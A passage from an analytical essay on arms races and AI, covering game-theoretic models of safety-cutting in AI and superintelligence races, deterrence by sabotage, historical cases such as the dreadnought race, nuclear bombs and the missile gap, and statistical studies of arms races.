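So the leader can maintain a safety level of $D/e$ without being undercut, or total safety if $D/e$ is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and $e=1$, it can maintain only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead and $e=0.4$, it can maintain 0.5. The follower then gets 0.3 whether it undercuts or concedes, so it has no reason to undercut. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula by the same reasoning, stated in words.

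A leader without a rival would choose total safety, since precautions would have no downside for it. The formula is thus a version of Omohundro's claim that rivalry makes developers less careful than they would like to be. The model gives the order in which teams finish and how careful they are, but not how many years the race takes.

The assumption that a disaster hits everyone fits superintelligence better than drones, because a faulty drone mostly harms people near it. If the leader's failure would leave the follower no worse off than the leader's success, conceding is worth $1-e$ to the follower however careless the leader is. The leader with $D=0.2$ and $e=0.4$ could then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The pressure to reduce safety is therefore probably weaker for ordinary military robots than the original model implies.

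The paper is best known for its result about information. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, $e=1$ | Chance of disaster, $e=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 29% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 24% |

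The race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's positions. Each then thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it has less reason to risk ruining its AI by skimping on safety. A team that knows it is weak will take that risk, and so will a leader that sees a rival close behind. The paper's abstract says that danger increases with knowledge, but the right-hand column shows an exception, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the text. When enmity is low, a leader needs to skimp on safety only if its rival is very close, and knowing the rival's position often reassures it.

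Adding teams increases the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and also when every team knows the capability of all the others. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team that neglects safety is then less likely to win.

### Luck, desperate laggards and repeated choices

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have net performance $k_i$ and $k_j$ after paying for safety, the first wins with probability

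$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and $m$ is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if $m=1$ and a 98 per cent chance if $m=20$. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then improves the odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they discover they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads matter a great deal.

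They expect races to be more decisive when a technology is a new version of an existing one, since everyone then knows how resources turn into results. Many military robots are new versions of existing technology. Other things being equal, their model would therefore predict more corner-cutting in a race to improve a known drone than in a race to create something nobody knows how to build. But an improved drone is unlikely to cause the kind of disaster the model assumes.

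A large lead doesn't always make a race safe either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap increases the danger, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the work. This reverses the prediction of $D/e$ that a longer lead always permits more caution.

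In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed 338 participants who played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

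The data did not support the researchers' main hypotheses, which they had registered in advance. Players facing a 90 per cent maximum were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and people's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds nearly twice as high in the fullest regressions. There was weaker evidence for the finding in the title, that players who were behind made more unsafe choices. This association was barely significant in one of those regressions ($p=0.048$) and not significant in another ($p=0.113$). The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment does not test how people treat a danger to both sides.

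In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, two firms observe each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge in the second model advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 4 per cent if both kept pace with safety. With a constant disaster risk, the firms would jointly do better by racing only if the risk were below 6 per cent a year. Even above that level, mutual restraint may not hold, because a firm that breaks away gains at its rival's expense. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low enough and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high enough. In between, either racing or restraint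 can be an equilibrium.

Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, as it was in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when cheating took years to notice. This differs from the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice* because each team in that model chooses only once, so knowledge of its rivals can only make it more or less cautious. Firms that can respond to each other also use that knowledge to catch cheating. The repeated model is more realistic for autonomous weapons, which governments develop over years.

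*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they race, and would take 69 under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of competition until the model reproduced the racing pace. The comparison is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of how much racing speeds up real companies.

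The rule is also very drastic. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that cuts research from 50 to 25 per cent of its computing takes only 4 months longer. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, stretching the period to 69 months would require cutting that share to about 0.06 per cent. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all three, because the other two slow down only partly.

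Gan also tries to separate the causes of haste. One is the contest for the prize, and another is that each company ignores the harm its speed may do to the others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. As with numbers and effort above, the result depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, its average share falls to 44 per cent.

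### The contest over reaction time

Militaries also compete to react faster once fighting starts. Suppose a defender's radar sees targets 6 kilometres away, an operator needs 8 seconds to approve a shot, and the interceptor takes 4 seconds to arrive. The defender has 120 seconds to stop a drone flying at 50 metres a second, but only 10 to stop a missile flying at 600. Approval and interception together take 12 seconds, so the missile gets through if an operator must approve the shot. Approval also takes too long when twenty drones arrive together, because an operator who approves the shots one by one needs 160 seconds.

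Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this problem in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Countries have had air defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s for this reason, though they have seldom used those modes in combat. Scharre expects the area in which machines act alone to grow. If one side lets its weapons make decisions at machine speed, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if it distrusts the machines and even if the faster decisions are worse.

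He compares the danger to high-frequency trading, where algorithms react in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody can halt a war that way, and fighting might escalate before commanders understand what is happening.

Scharre thinks a battlefield where humans can't keep up along an entire front is "several decades from now", and that human judgement may be worth keeping even if AI becomes better at many of the tasks. His estimate comes from experience of how slowly armies change, not from a model. He also says that armies change according to what works in battle, so a long war could presumably bring such a battlefield sooner.

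However, Scharre's account of past military revolutions weakens Omohundro's other premise. He says finding the best way to use a technology matters most, not "getting the technology first." If so, a military that rushes out an autonomous weapon before working out tactics for it may gain little.

### Racing to superintelligence

Some recent work concerns a much larger prize, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race for it between the United States and China would carry three risks. The first two are familiar from other arms races. A state that starts the race may lose it, and the race may cause a war, because each side might misjudge the other's AI and expect to win, or fear that the balance was about to shift against it. The third,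 which is new, is that humans might lose control of the AI, in which case it wouldn't matter which state had built it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why racing would make that loss more likely. Researchers need time to study systems at one level of capability before building the next, and a race shortens the time at every level. It also draws people and computing power away from safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, capability gets further ahead of safety because capability advances faster and safety may advance more slowly.

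Slower development isn't always safer, though. Gan distinguishes the danger of creating a more capable system from the danger of having one in use. If all the danger came from use and safety research made no progress, going slowly would only prolong the exposure. The case for slowing down therefore depends on researchers learning enough in the extra time to offset the longer exposure.

Models disagree about whether a shared danger would restrain racing states. Economists usually expect investors to wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this reasoning fails in a race if a catastrophe would hurt a state equally whether it or its rival caused it. The harm would then be the same whether the state led or followed, so only the advantage of being first would affect its choice.

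The cost cancels only if the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the state does. This may be roughly true if the race would go on at the same pace without that state. But if the state's restraint leads its rival to slow down, or if the state is more careful than its rival, its choice changes the probability and the cost does not cancel. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high enough risk prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, which is the stag hunt described in the previous section.

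Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that can pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A simplified calculation shows what their result depends on. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. Racing is then worth $0.9\times0.85-0.15C$, where $C$ is how bad a catastrophe would be, and pausing is worth 0.5. The state should pause if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.8 times as bad as winning is good.

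Their fuller model adds differences in capability and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Depending on these, both states may prefer to pause whatever the other does, both may race, each may pause only if it trusts the other to, or the state that is ahead may pause while the other races. Evenly matched states are the most likely to race. Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which are a weak guide to how the leaders of either state weigh a catastrophe against losing. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

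### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states could restrain one another without trust. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would threaten them whether it succeeded or lost control of its system, so they would have reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. They could covertly spoil a model's training, attack a data centre over the internet or bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to agree in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

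If the threat of sabotage worked, states would have much less reason to hurry, since pulling ahead would invite an attack. But the sabotage would have to be very reliable. If success is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 20, the project is worth starting unless rivals stop it more than 80 per cent of the time. If success is worth 1,000, they would have to stop it more than 98 per cent of the time. The more success is worth, the harder it is to deter a state from trying, unless sabotage also brings heavy losses beyond the project itself.

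Rivals would also have to notice the project in time. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can come after an attack, sabotage has to come before the AI is ready. Hidden capabilities, which weaken restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would shorten the warning. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list watching rival projects and defining the threshold for an attack among the problems with no neat technical solution. A government that expected sabotage might hide or scatter its computers, or try to finish before anyone could act, which would make the race faster and more secretive. A state whose data centre had been bombed might also treat the attack as the start of a war, the second danger that Rendall and colleagues describe.

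The proposal would do little against a race in ordinary military robots. It relies on a rival being able to find and damage large, expensive data centres, but the software that lets a drone pick out a tank can run on the drone itself, and an army can keep copies anywhere.

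## Historical cases: battleships, nuclear weapons and the missile gap

A model can show what happens if states react to their rivals, but not whether they do. Historians can often tell whether states did so in the best-known arms races of the twentieth century, because governments have released many of the intelligence reports they acted on. These reports contain dated predictions of what the other side would build, and historians now know fairly well what it was actually building.

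### The dreadnought race

Germany began building a battle fleet against Britain with its Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones, which he thought would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. But according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), British naval planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany until well after 1906.

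Britain probably didn't build HMS Dreadnought mainly in response to Germany. Completed in 1906, the ship carried ten heavy guns where most earlier battleships had four, and it made those ships obsolete. According to the local-history page *High Seas Fleet Surrender 03*, standardised parts allowed its builders to finish in a year and a day. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, also gave it gun turrets ordered for two other ships. The United States and Japan were already working on similar battleships, so the type would have appeared within a few years anyway.

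Germany added the new type of battleship to its existing programme. Its 1906 bill provided for three large ships a year, and its 1908 bill raised this to four a year for the next four years.

Late in 1908 the Admiralty received reports that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of its published timetable. Builders were apparently collecting materials in November for ships they weren't due to start until April. British planners had assumed that Germany would have at most 13 dreadnoughts (battleships and battle cruisers of the new type) by spring 1912. They now thought 17 likely and 21 possible, against 18 for Britain, as Seligmann recounts in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*.

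The Admiralty had some grounds for alarm. Its attaché in Berlin, Philip Dumas, had toured the German shipyards in 1906 and reported that they could complete nine battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months. Turrets took longer to make than hulls, so the pace also depended on Krupp, which supplied most of Germany's heavy guns. Krupp's works at Essen were growing by about five acres a year. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun factory, warned the Admiralty about the expansion in 1906. He stood to profit from a bigger British programme, and the Controller of the Navy asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". But the Admiralty already knew that Krupp was expanding.

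Historians disagree about how sincere the Admiralty was. Nicholas Lambert has suggested that it exploited public fear of Germany to get money. Seligmann argues that intelligence gathered over several years started and drove the panic.

In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told Parliament that other powers fixed the limits of the British navy, according to a cable report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. He was saying plainly that Britain matched its rivals. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts the year before and now ordered eight, although Lloyd George and Churchill had opposed such a large programme.

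The extra German ships never came. Germany had only five dreadnoughts in February 1911, according to a hostile newspaper account held by the National Library of New Zealand. It had nine at the end of March 1912, counting by when ships entered service, which was eight fewer than the Admiralty had feared and four fewer than it had expected before the scare.

Without Germany, a British government that had promised to cut spending would almost certainly have ordered fewer ships in 1909. The rivalry increased the number of dreadnoughts Britain built but did much less to bring forward their invention. The race also continued after one side fell behind, contrary to the models in which laggards become discouraged. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Bönker considers the race decided almost as soon as it began, but German naval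 leaders refused to admit it, and talks on limiting the fleets failed in 1912.

### The German, American and Soviet atomic bombs

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and physicists soon realised that this might make a bomb possible. Refugee scientists in the United States feared that Germany would build one first, and their warnings helped to start the American project. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research to a civilian council. Germany had therefore largely dropped out of the race when the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, an enormous industrial programme, that same year.

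Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, led a group whose last reactor, in spring 1945, failed to sustain a chain reaction, which an American reactor had done in December 1942. Germany also had no factory able to produce enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a weapon. These facts contradict a passing remark by Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

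Late in 1944 an American intelligence team following the Allied armies found papers showing how small the German project was. The Americans did not slow their own work, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and they tested their bomb in July. They had already spent most of the money and were still at war with Japan. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains the start of the project better than its completion. Without that fear, the United States would probably have left such an expensive and uncertain project until after the war.

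Stalin made an atomic bomb an urgent priority in 1945, after the Americans had used theirs. American intelligence made its first forecast in October 1946, when the office that became the CIA's analytical branch predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

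Most American atomic scientists were more accurate, having expected at the end of the war that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) that the first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. So whether the Soviet bomb came sooner than forecast depends on which forecast one uses. Most politicians had forgotten the scientists' estimate or had never heard of it.

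The CIA's analysts misjudged the Soviet bomb programme mainly because they underestimated its uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the rich ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore was often 1 or 2 per cent. Prewar surveys suggested Soviet reserves of about 2,200 tons. In January 1947 an informant reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping out 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American industry made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of metal a month. At that rate the known stocks and reserves would have run out in under four years. The analysts concluded that the Soviet programme must be going badly. They should have doubted their reserve estimate instead, because Soviet miners were already working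 deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had missed.

The analysts also calculated a worst case, in which Soviet work from mid-1947 went as fast as American work had gone after December 1942. That put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950, only four months after the actual test.

Historians still argue about what caused the failure. In a Texas National Security Review roundtable on *Nuclear Spies*, reviewers reject the book's claim that more centralised intelligence would have done better. One of them, Rovner, blames growing barriers to contributions from scientists outside government.

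Spying saved the Soviet project "a year or two", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Without it the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still two or three years before the CIA's most probable date, so espionage explains at most about half of the CIA's error of nearly four years. The Soviet designers closely followed the American plutonium bomb, but they still had to mine the uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. German specialists helped them make uranium metal. Soviet physicists had been studying fission since before the war, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. They also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb could work. Nobody can say how many months each of these saved, because stolen drawings are of little use to a country without the scientists and factories to follow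 them.

Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* explains that Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own work. They evidently expected their rival to match them. They didn't know that American aircraft could detect radioactive debris from a test, and Truman announced the Soviet test in September.

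### The hydrogen bomb

Several American scientists and politicians, notably the physicist Edward Teller, argued that the United States should respond to the Soviet test by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". In this weapon, an atomic bomb would set off the fusion of heavy hydrogen, releasing up to a thousand times as much energy as the bombs of 1945. Theorists had worked on the idea for seven years, but it had been a low priority. Advocates said that the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later, and that the United States would become a second-class power if it held back.

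The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. In October 1949 all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But they recommended making more material for atomic bombs, developing smaller weapons for the battlefield, and using a little fusion fuel to boost atomic explosions.

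They gave a concentrated effort a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. But they objected that a bomb with no upper limit to its power could be used only to kill civilians on a vast scale. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to develop it. They saw no large advantage in being first, arguing that the country's many atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a Super.

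Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the Super. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could be sure of a design without a full-scale test, which other countries would probably detect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, restraint is easier when cheating is noticed quickly, and the Super met that condition unusually well.

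Truman rejected the committee's advice and ordered a major programme early in 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, with a force of 10 million tons of TNT. This was a laboratory apparatus that used liquid fuel, but in March 1954 the Americans tested a design that aircraft could carry. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, but only the American design could be enlarged almost without limit. The Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

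York used these dates to estimate what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would still have tested its smaller bomb in August 1953. The Americans would then have begun a crash programme, with better computers and more data than in 1950, and succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956.

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
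|---|---|---|---|
| American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

On this estimate, Truman's decision brought the American bomb forward by about three years, and probably the Soviet one by one to three. York thought Soviet scientists had learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed, and might have got clues from the fallout. Even in his worst case, he saw little danger to the United States. A country needs several years to go from a prototype to a large stock of weapons, so a lead of a few months in testing would hardly have mattered.

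These dates are an expert's judgement, and there are reasons to doubt the effect on the Soviet programme. York notes that both countries began high-priority work in late 1949 or early 1950, so Soviet leaders did not wait for Truman's decision. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that his scientists had learned anything useful from the fallout. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

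There is a stronger case that rivalry sped up the American bomb. Low-priority research became a national programme within five months of the Soviet test, although most of the official scientific advisers would have preferred never to have the weapon. Omohundro had a slightly different situation in mind, in which developers want a weapon but need more time to make it safe, whereas these advisers objected to the bomb's purpose.

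### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched two Sputnik satellites that autumn. American intelligence agencies concluded in December that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The CIA accepted this claim, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the agency. That year the US defense secretary said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

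By early 1960 the agencies no longer believed that the Soviet Union was running a crash missile programme. They had expected 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but had counted only 15 by August. Their forecasts were still far too high.

| Soviet ICBM launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' forecast of February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
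| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The Soviet Union had decided to deploy very few of the SS-6 missiles it was testing, but the analysts assumed it would build large numbers. The SS-6 was huge and needed extensive launch facilities, and crews could not keep its super-cold fuel in the missile for long. Soviet engineers were already developing a smaller replacement.

The failure to find Soviet launchers should have raised doubts about the missile gap. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers, but they found no sign of such a workforce. In 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch areas and could confirm only the test range. But American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so believers in the gap could say the missiles were there. The flights ended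 after the Soviet Union shot down a plane in May 1960.

Each military service also favoured figures that suited its own budget. In August 1960 the Air Force, which operated American bombers and ICBMs, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200. This fits the domestic explanation of arms races, though the Army and Navy's prediction was much closer to the actual number.

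Two new sources of information settled the matter. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said in spring 1961 that the gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has published. The Air Force still said about 50. The agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. Their forecast was fairly accurate because launch sites took about two years to build and could now be photographed during construction.

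By then the United States had several dozen ICBMs in service and submarines on patrol with 16 nuclear missiles each. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build the new Minuteman ICBM twice as fast. The buildup continued after the September estimate, and by 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs, 1,000 of them Minutemen.

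The build-up continued after the correction, which suggests that contractors, the Air Force and political promises were by then sustaining it. But Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, kept the number of missiles below what the Air Force wanted, so the correction may have had some effect. The United States had been developing missiles before Sputnik, so it would still have built them without the supposed gap, but probably fewer of them or more slowly.

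In March 1963 American analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, according to another State Department publication, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). By October 1972 it had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified estimate in The Black Vault, an online archive. That was almost 50% more than the United States had. The mistaken American belief in a missile gap may thus have helped to create a real Soviet lead, though Soviet generals and missile designers had their own reasons to want more missiles.

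### Underestimates, overestimates and the build-up

The CIA underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and the Soviet test in 1949 shocked Washington into a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The same mistake had probably slowed that work before the test, since few people saw any hurry while the American monopoly seemed likely to last. If officials had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949, they might have started on the hydrogen bomb earlier, or reacted to the test calmly. So it isn't clear that underestimating a rival increases the total effort, but it can concentrate the effort into a sudden rush, when governments are least likely to listen to people who want to go slowly.

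When states overestimate their rivals, they try to match weapons that don't exist. Britain ordered dreadnoughts against German ships that never appeared, the United States began an atomic bomb project against a German one that soon lost priority, and Kennedy expanded a missile programme to close a gap that did not exist. In Richardson's equations, overestimating the rival by 25 per cent was enough to turn a stable race into a runaway one. The American forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was too high by a factor of at least 35. Spending did not grow on anything like that scale, because budgets and factories change slowly and other agencies disputed the Air Force's figures.

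Governments buy more weapons when they learn that a rival is stronger than they thought. But by the time they learn that a rival is weaker, they have usually signed the contracts, and cancelling them would put people out of work and embarrass whoever raised the alarm. Overestimating or underestimating a rival can therefore leave a state with more weapons than it would have bought with accurate information.

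This also makes bluffing risky. Khrushchev boasted to make the Soviet Union look too strong to attack, but his boasts helped American politicians argue for a larger arsenal. Mahnken advises that states could mislead rivals into wasting money, but he overlooks that rivals might spend it on something useful.

### How far the cases apply to military robots

Famous arms races are a poor guide to how often rivals race, because the races that didn't happen get less attention. Sweden worked on an atomic bomb after the war and gave it up in the 1960s, although the nuclear-armed Soviet Union was close by. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union secretly went on to build an enormous programme. Someone who studied only these cases might conclude that states seldom match their rivals. The Cold War cases also belong to a single rivalry, so they are not three independent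 tests. The Soviet atomic bomb led to the American hydrogen bomb, and fear of nuclear attack made missiles so alarming.

The comparison with military AI is also weaker because AI relies on software. The earlier weapons all depended on something large and slow to make, such as a gun turret, a uranium plant or a launch site. Analysts who looked in the right place could count these and estimate how many weapons might follow. A targeting program leaves no comparable trace, and an army can copy it to thousands of drones in a day. Satellite images disproved the missile gap in about a year, but mistakes about a rival's autonomous weapons may last longer.

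The General Advisory Committee knew of no civilian use for the Super, so a government that chose not to build it could expect nobody else in its country to do so. But the cameras, chips, batteries and navigation software in a small drone all have civilian buyers, so companies would keep improving them even if every army lost interest. An army that falls behind can also buy many of the same parts as its rival. An arms race should therefore speed up the basic technology less than it did for the hydrogen bomb. It may still greatly affect how soon an army puts that technology into a weapon and how much testing it does first.

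The comparison holds better for large robotic ships and aircraft, which still need shipyards, engines and years of construction. A rival can count the hulls, much as Dumas inspected the German yards, but will find it harder to tell how many can fight without a crew controlling them from shore.

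## Statistical studies, survey experiments and war games

Historians mostly study famous arms races, but statisticians can list every pair of rival states over a long period, including pairs that never raced, and look for what sets the racing pairs apart. This requires a rule for identifying an arms race from numerical data.

### Counting arms races

Most of these studies use records from the Correlates of War project, which estimates each state's military spending and troop numbers for every year since 1816. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace scored disputes between great powers by multiplying together the two sides' growth rates in military spending just before the dispute. A high score meant an arms race. But a dispute can score high even if only one side is arming quickly. Growth of 20 per cent a year on one side and 5 per cent on the other gives a score of 100, the same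 as growth of 10 per cent on both sides. In 1983 Paul Diehl proposed a stricter rule, under which both states must raise spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year for three years.

The alliances that Richardson studied would probably pass Diehl's test, since their combined budgets grew by 9.7 per cent a year between 1909 and 1913, but a race in drones probably would not. If two rivals each spent 1 per cent of their military budget on drones and raised that amount tenfold in three years, with other military spending unchanged, their total budgets would grow by only 2.9 per cent a year, too slowly to count as a race under his rule. Both rules also show only that two states armed at the same time, not that either armed because of the other.

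Much of this research is about whether arms races lead to war. Wallace found that great-power disputes usually became wars if an arms race came first and rarely did otherwise, while Diehl's rule produced a much weaker link. Susan Sample re-examined the disagreement in the 1990s and concluded that mutual build-ups did make such disputes more dangerous, though less clearly after 1945. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison noticed that these studies all began with disputes, and so left out any race that had frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. In 2005 they first identified races between pairs of states that regarded each other as enemies, then checked what followed, and found that races still made both disputes and wars more likely.

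Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) studied when arms races occur in the history of a rivalry. They found races mainly between long-standing rivals, and the link between races and war also depended on that setting. Rider had earlier found that rivals were more likely to begin a race if they were contesting territory. States therefore seem to arm with particular enemies in mind, though two governments quarrelling over a border have a reason to arm even if neither looks at what the other is buying. Causation can also run the other way, because a neighbour's new weapons may turn a minor quarrel into a serious one.

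### Reaction or momentum

A more direct method is to ask whether one state's spending helps to predict the other's. If $m_{A,t}$ is state A's military spending in year $t$ and $m_{B,t}$ is its rival's, a simple version is

$$m_{A,t}=\alpha+\beta\,m_{A,t-1}+\gamma\,m_{B,t-1}+u_t$$

Here $\beta$ measures momentum, the tendency of last year's budget to carry over into this year's, and $\gamma$ measures reaction to the rival. The constant $\alpha$ is spending that depends on neither, and $u_t$ is what the equation doesn't explain. If $\gamma$ is zero, knowing what B spent doesn't improve a forecast of what A will spend. Economists call checking whether $\gamma$ is zero a test of Granger causality, after Clive Granger, though it tests prediction and not causation in the ordinary sense.

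Studies of this kind on the United States and the Soviet Union reached conflicting results, and often found that a state's own last budget predicted its next one far better than its rival's did. This is weaker evidence for the domestic explanation of arms races than it seems, because a small yearly reaction can build up. Suppose the coefficient on A's own last budget is $\beta=0.9$ and the coefficient on B's is $\gamma=0.05$. If B permanently raises its spending by $10 billion, A adds only $0.5 billion the next year. But most of that addition carries over each year while A keeps reacting, so A's budget eventually rises by $\gamma/(1-\beta)=0.5$ of B's increase, or $5 billion.

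Results also differ between pairs of rivals. J. Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found signs that India and Pakistan reacted to each other's military spending, but little consistent evidence that Greece and Turkey did, though both pairs have been hostile for decades. The difference is hard to explain because so few rivalries have long and reliable budget records.

The missile gap shows how such a regression can miss a real reaction. The actual number of Soviet launchers did not rise between mid-1960 and mid-1961, so an analyst who compared it with American missile orders would conclude that the United States was ignoring its rival, when it was reacting to inflated forecasts. In 1986, Charles Ostrom and Robin Marra instead used American estimates of Soviet spending and found that these helped explain American budgets, alongside domestic influences such as public opinion. Foresight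 causes a similar problem, because a government that expects its rival to arm next year may arm this year, which makes the rival look like the one reacting.

### Who acquires drones

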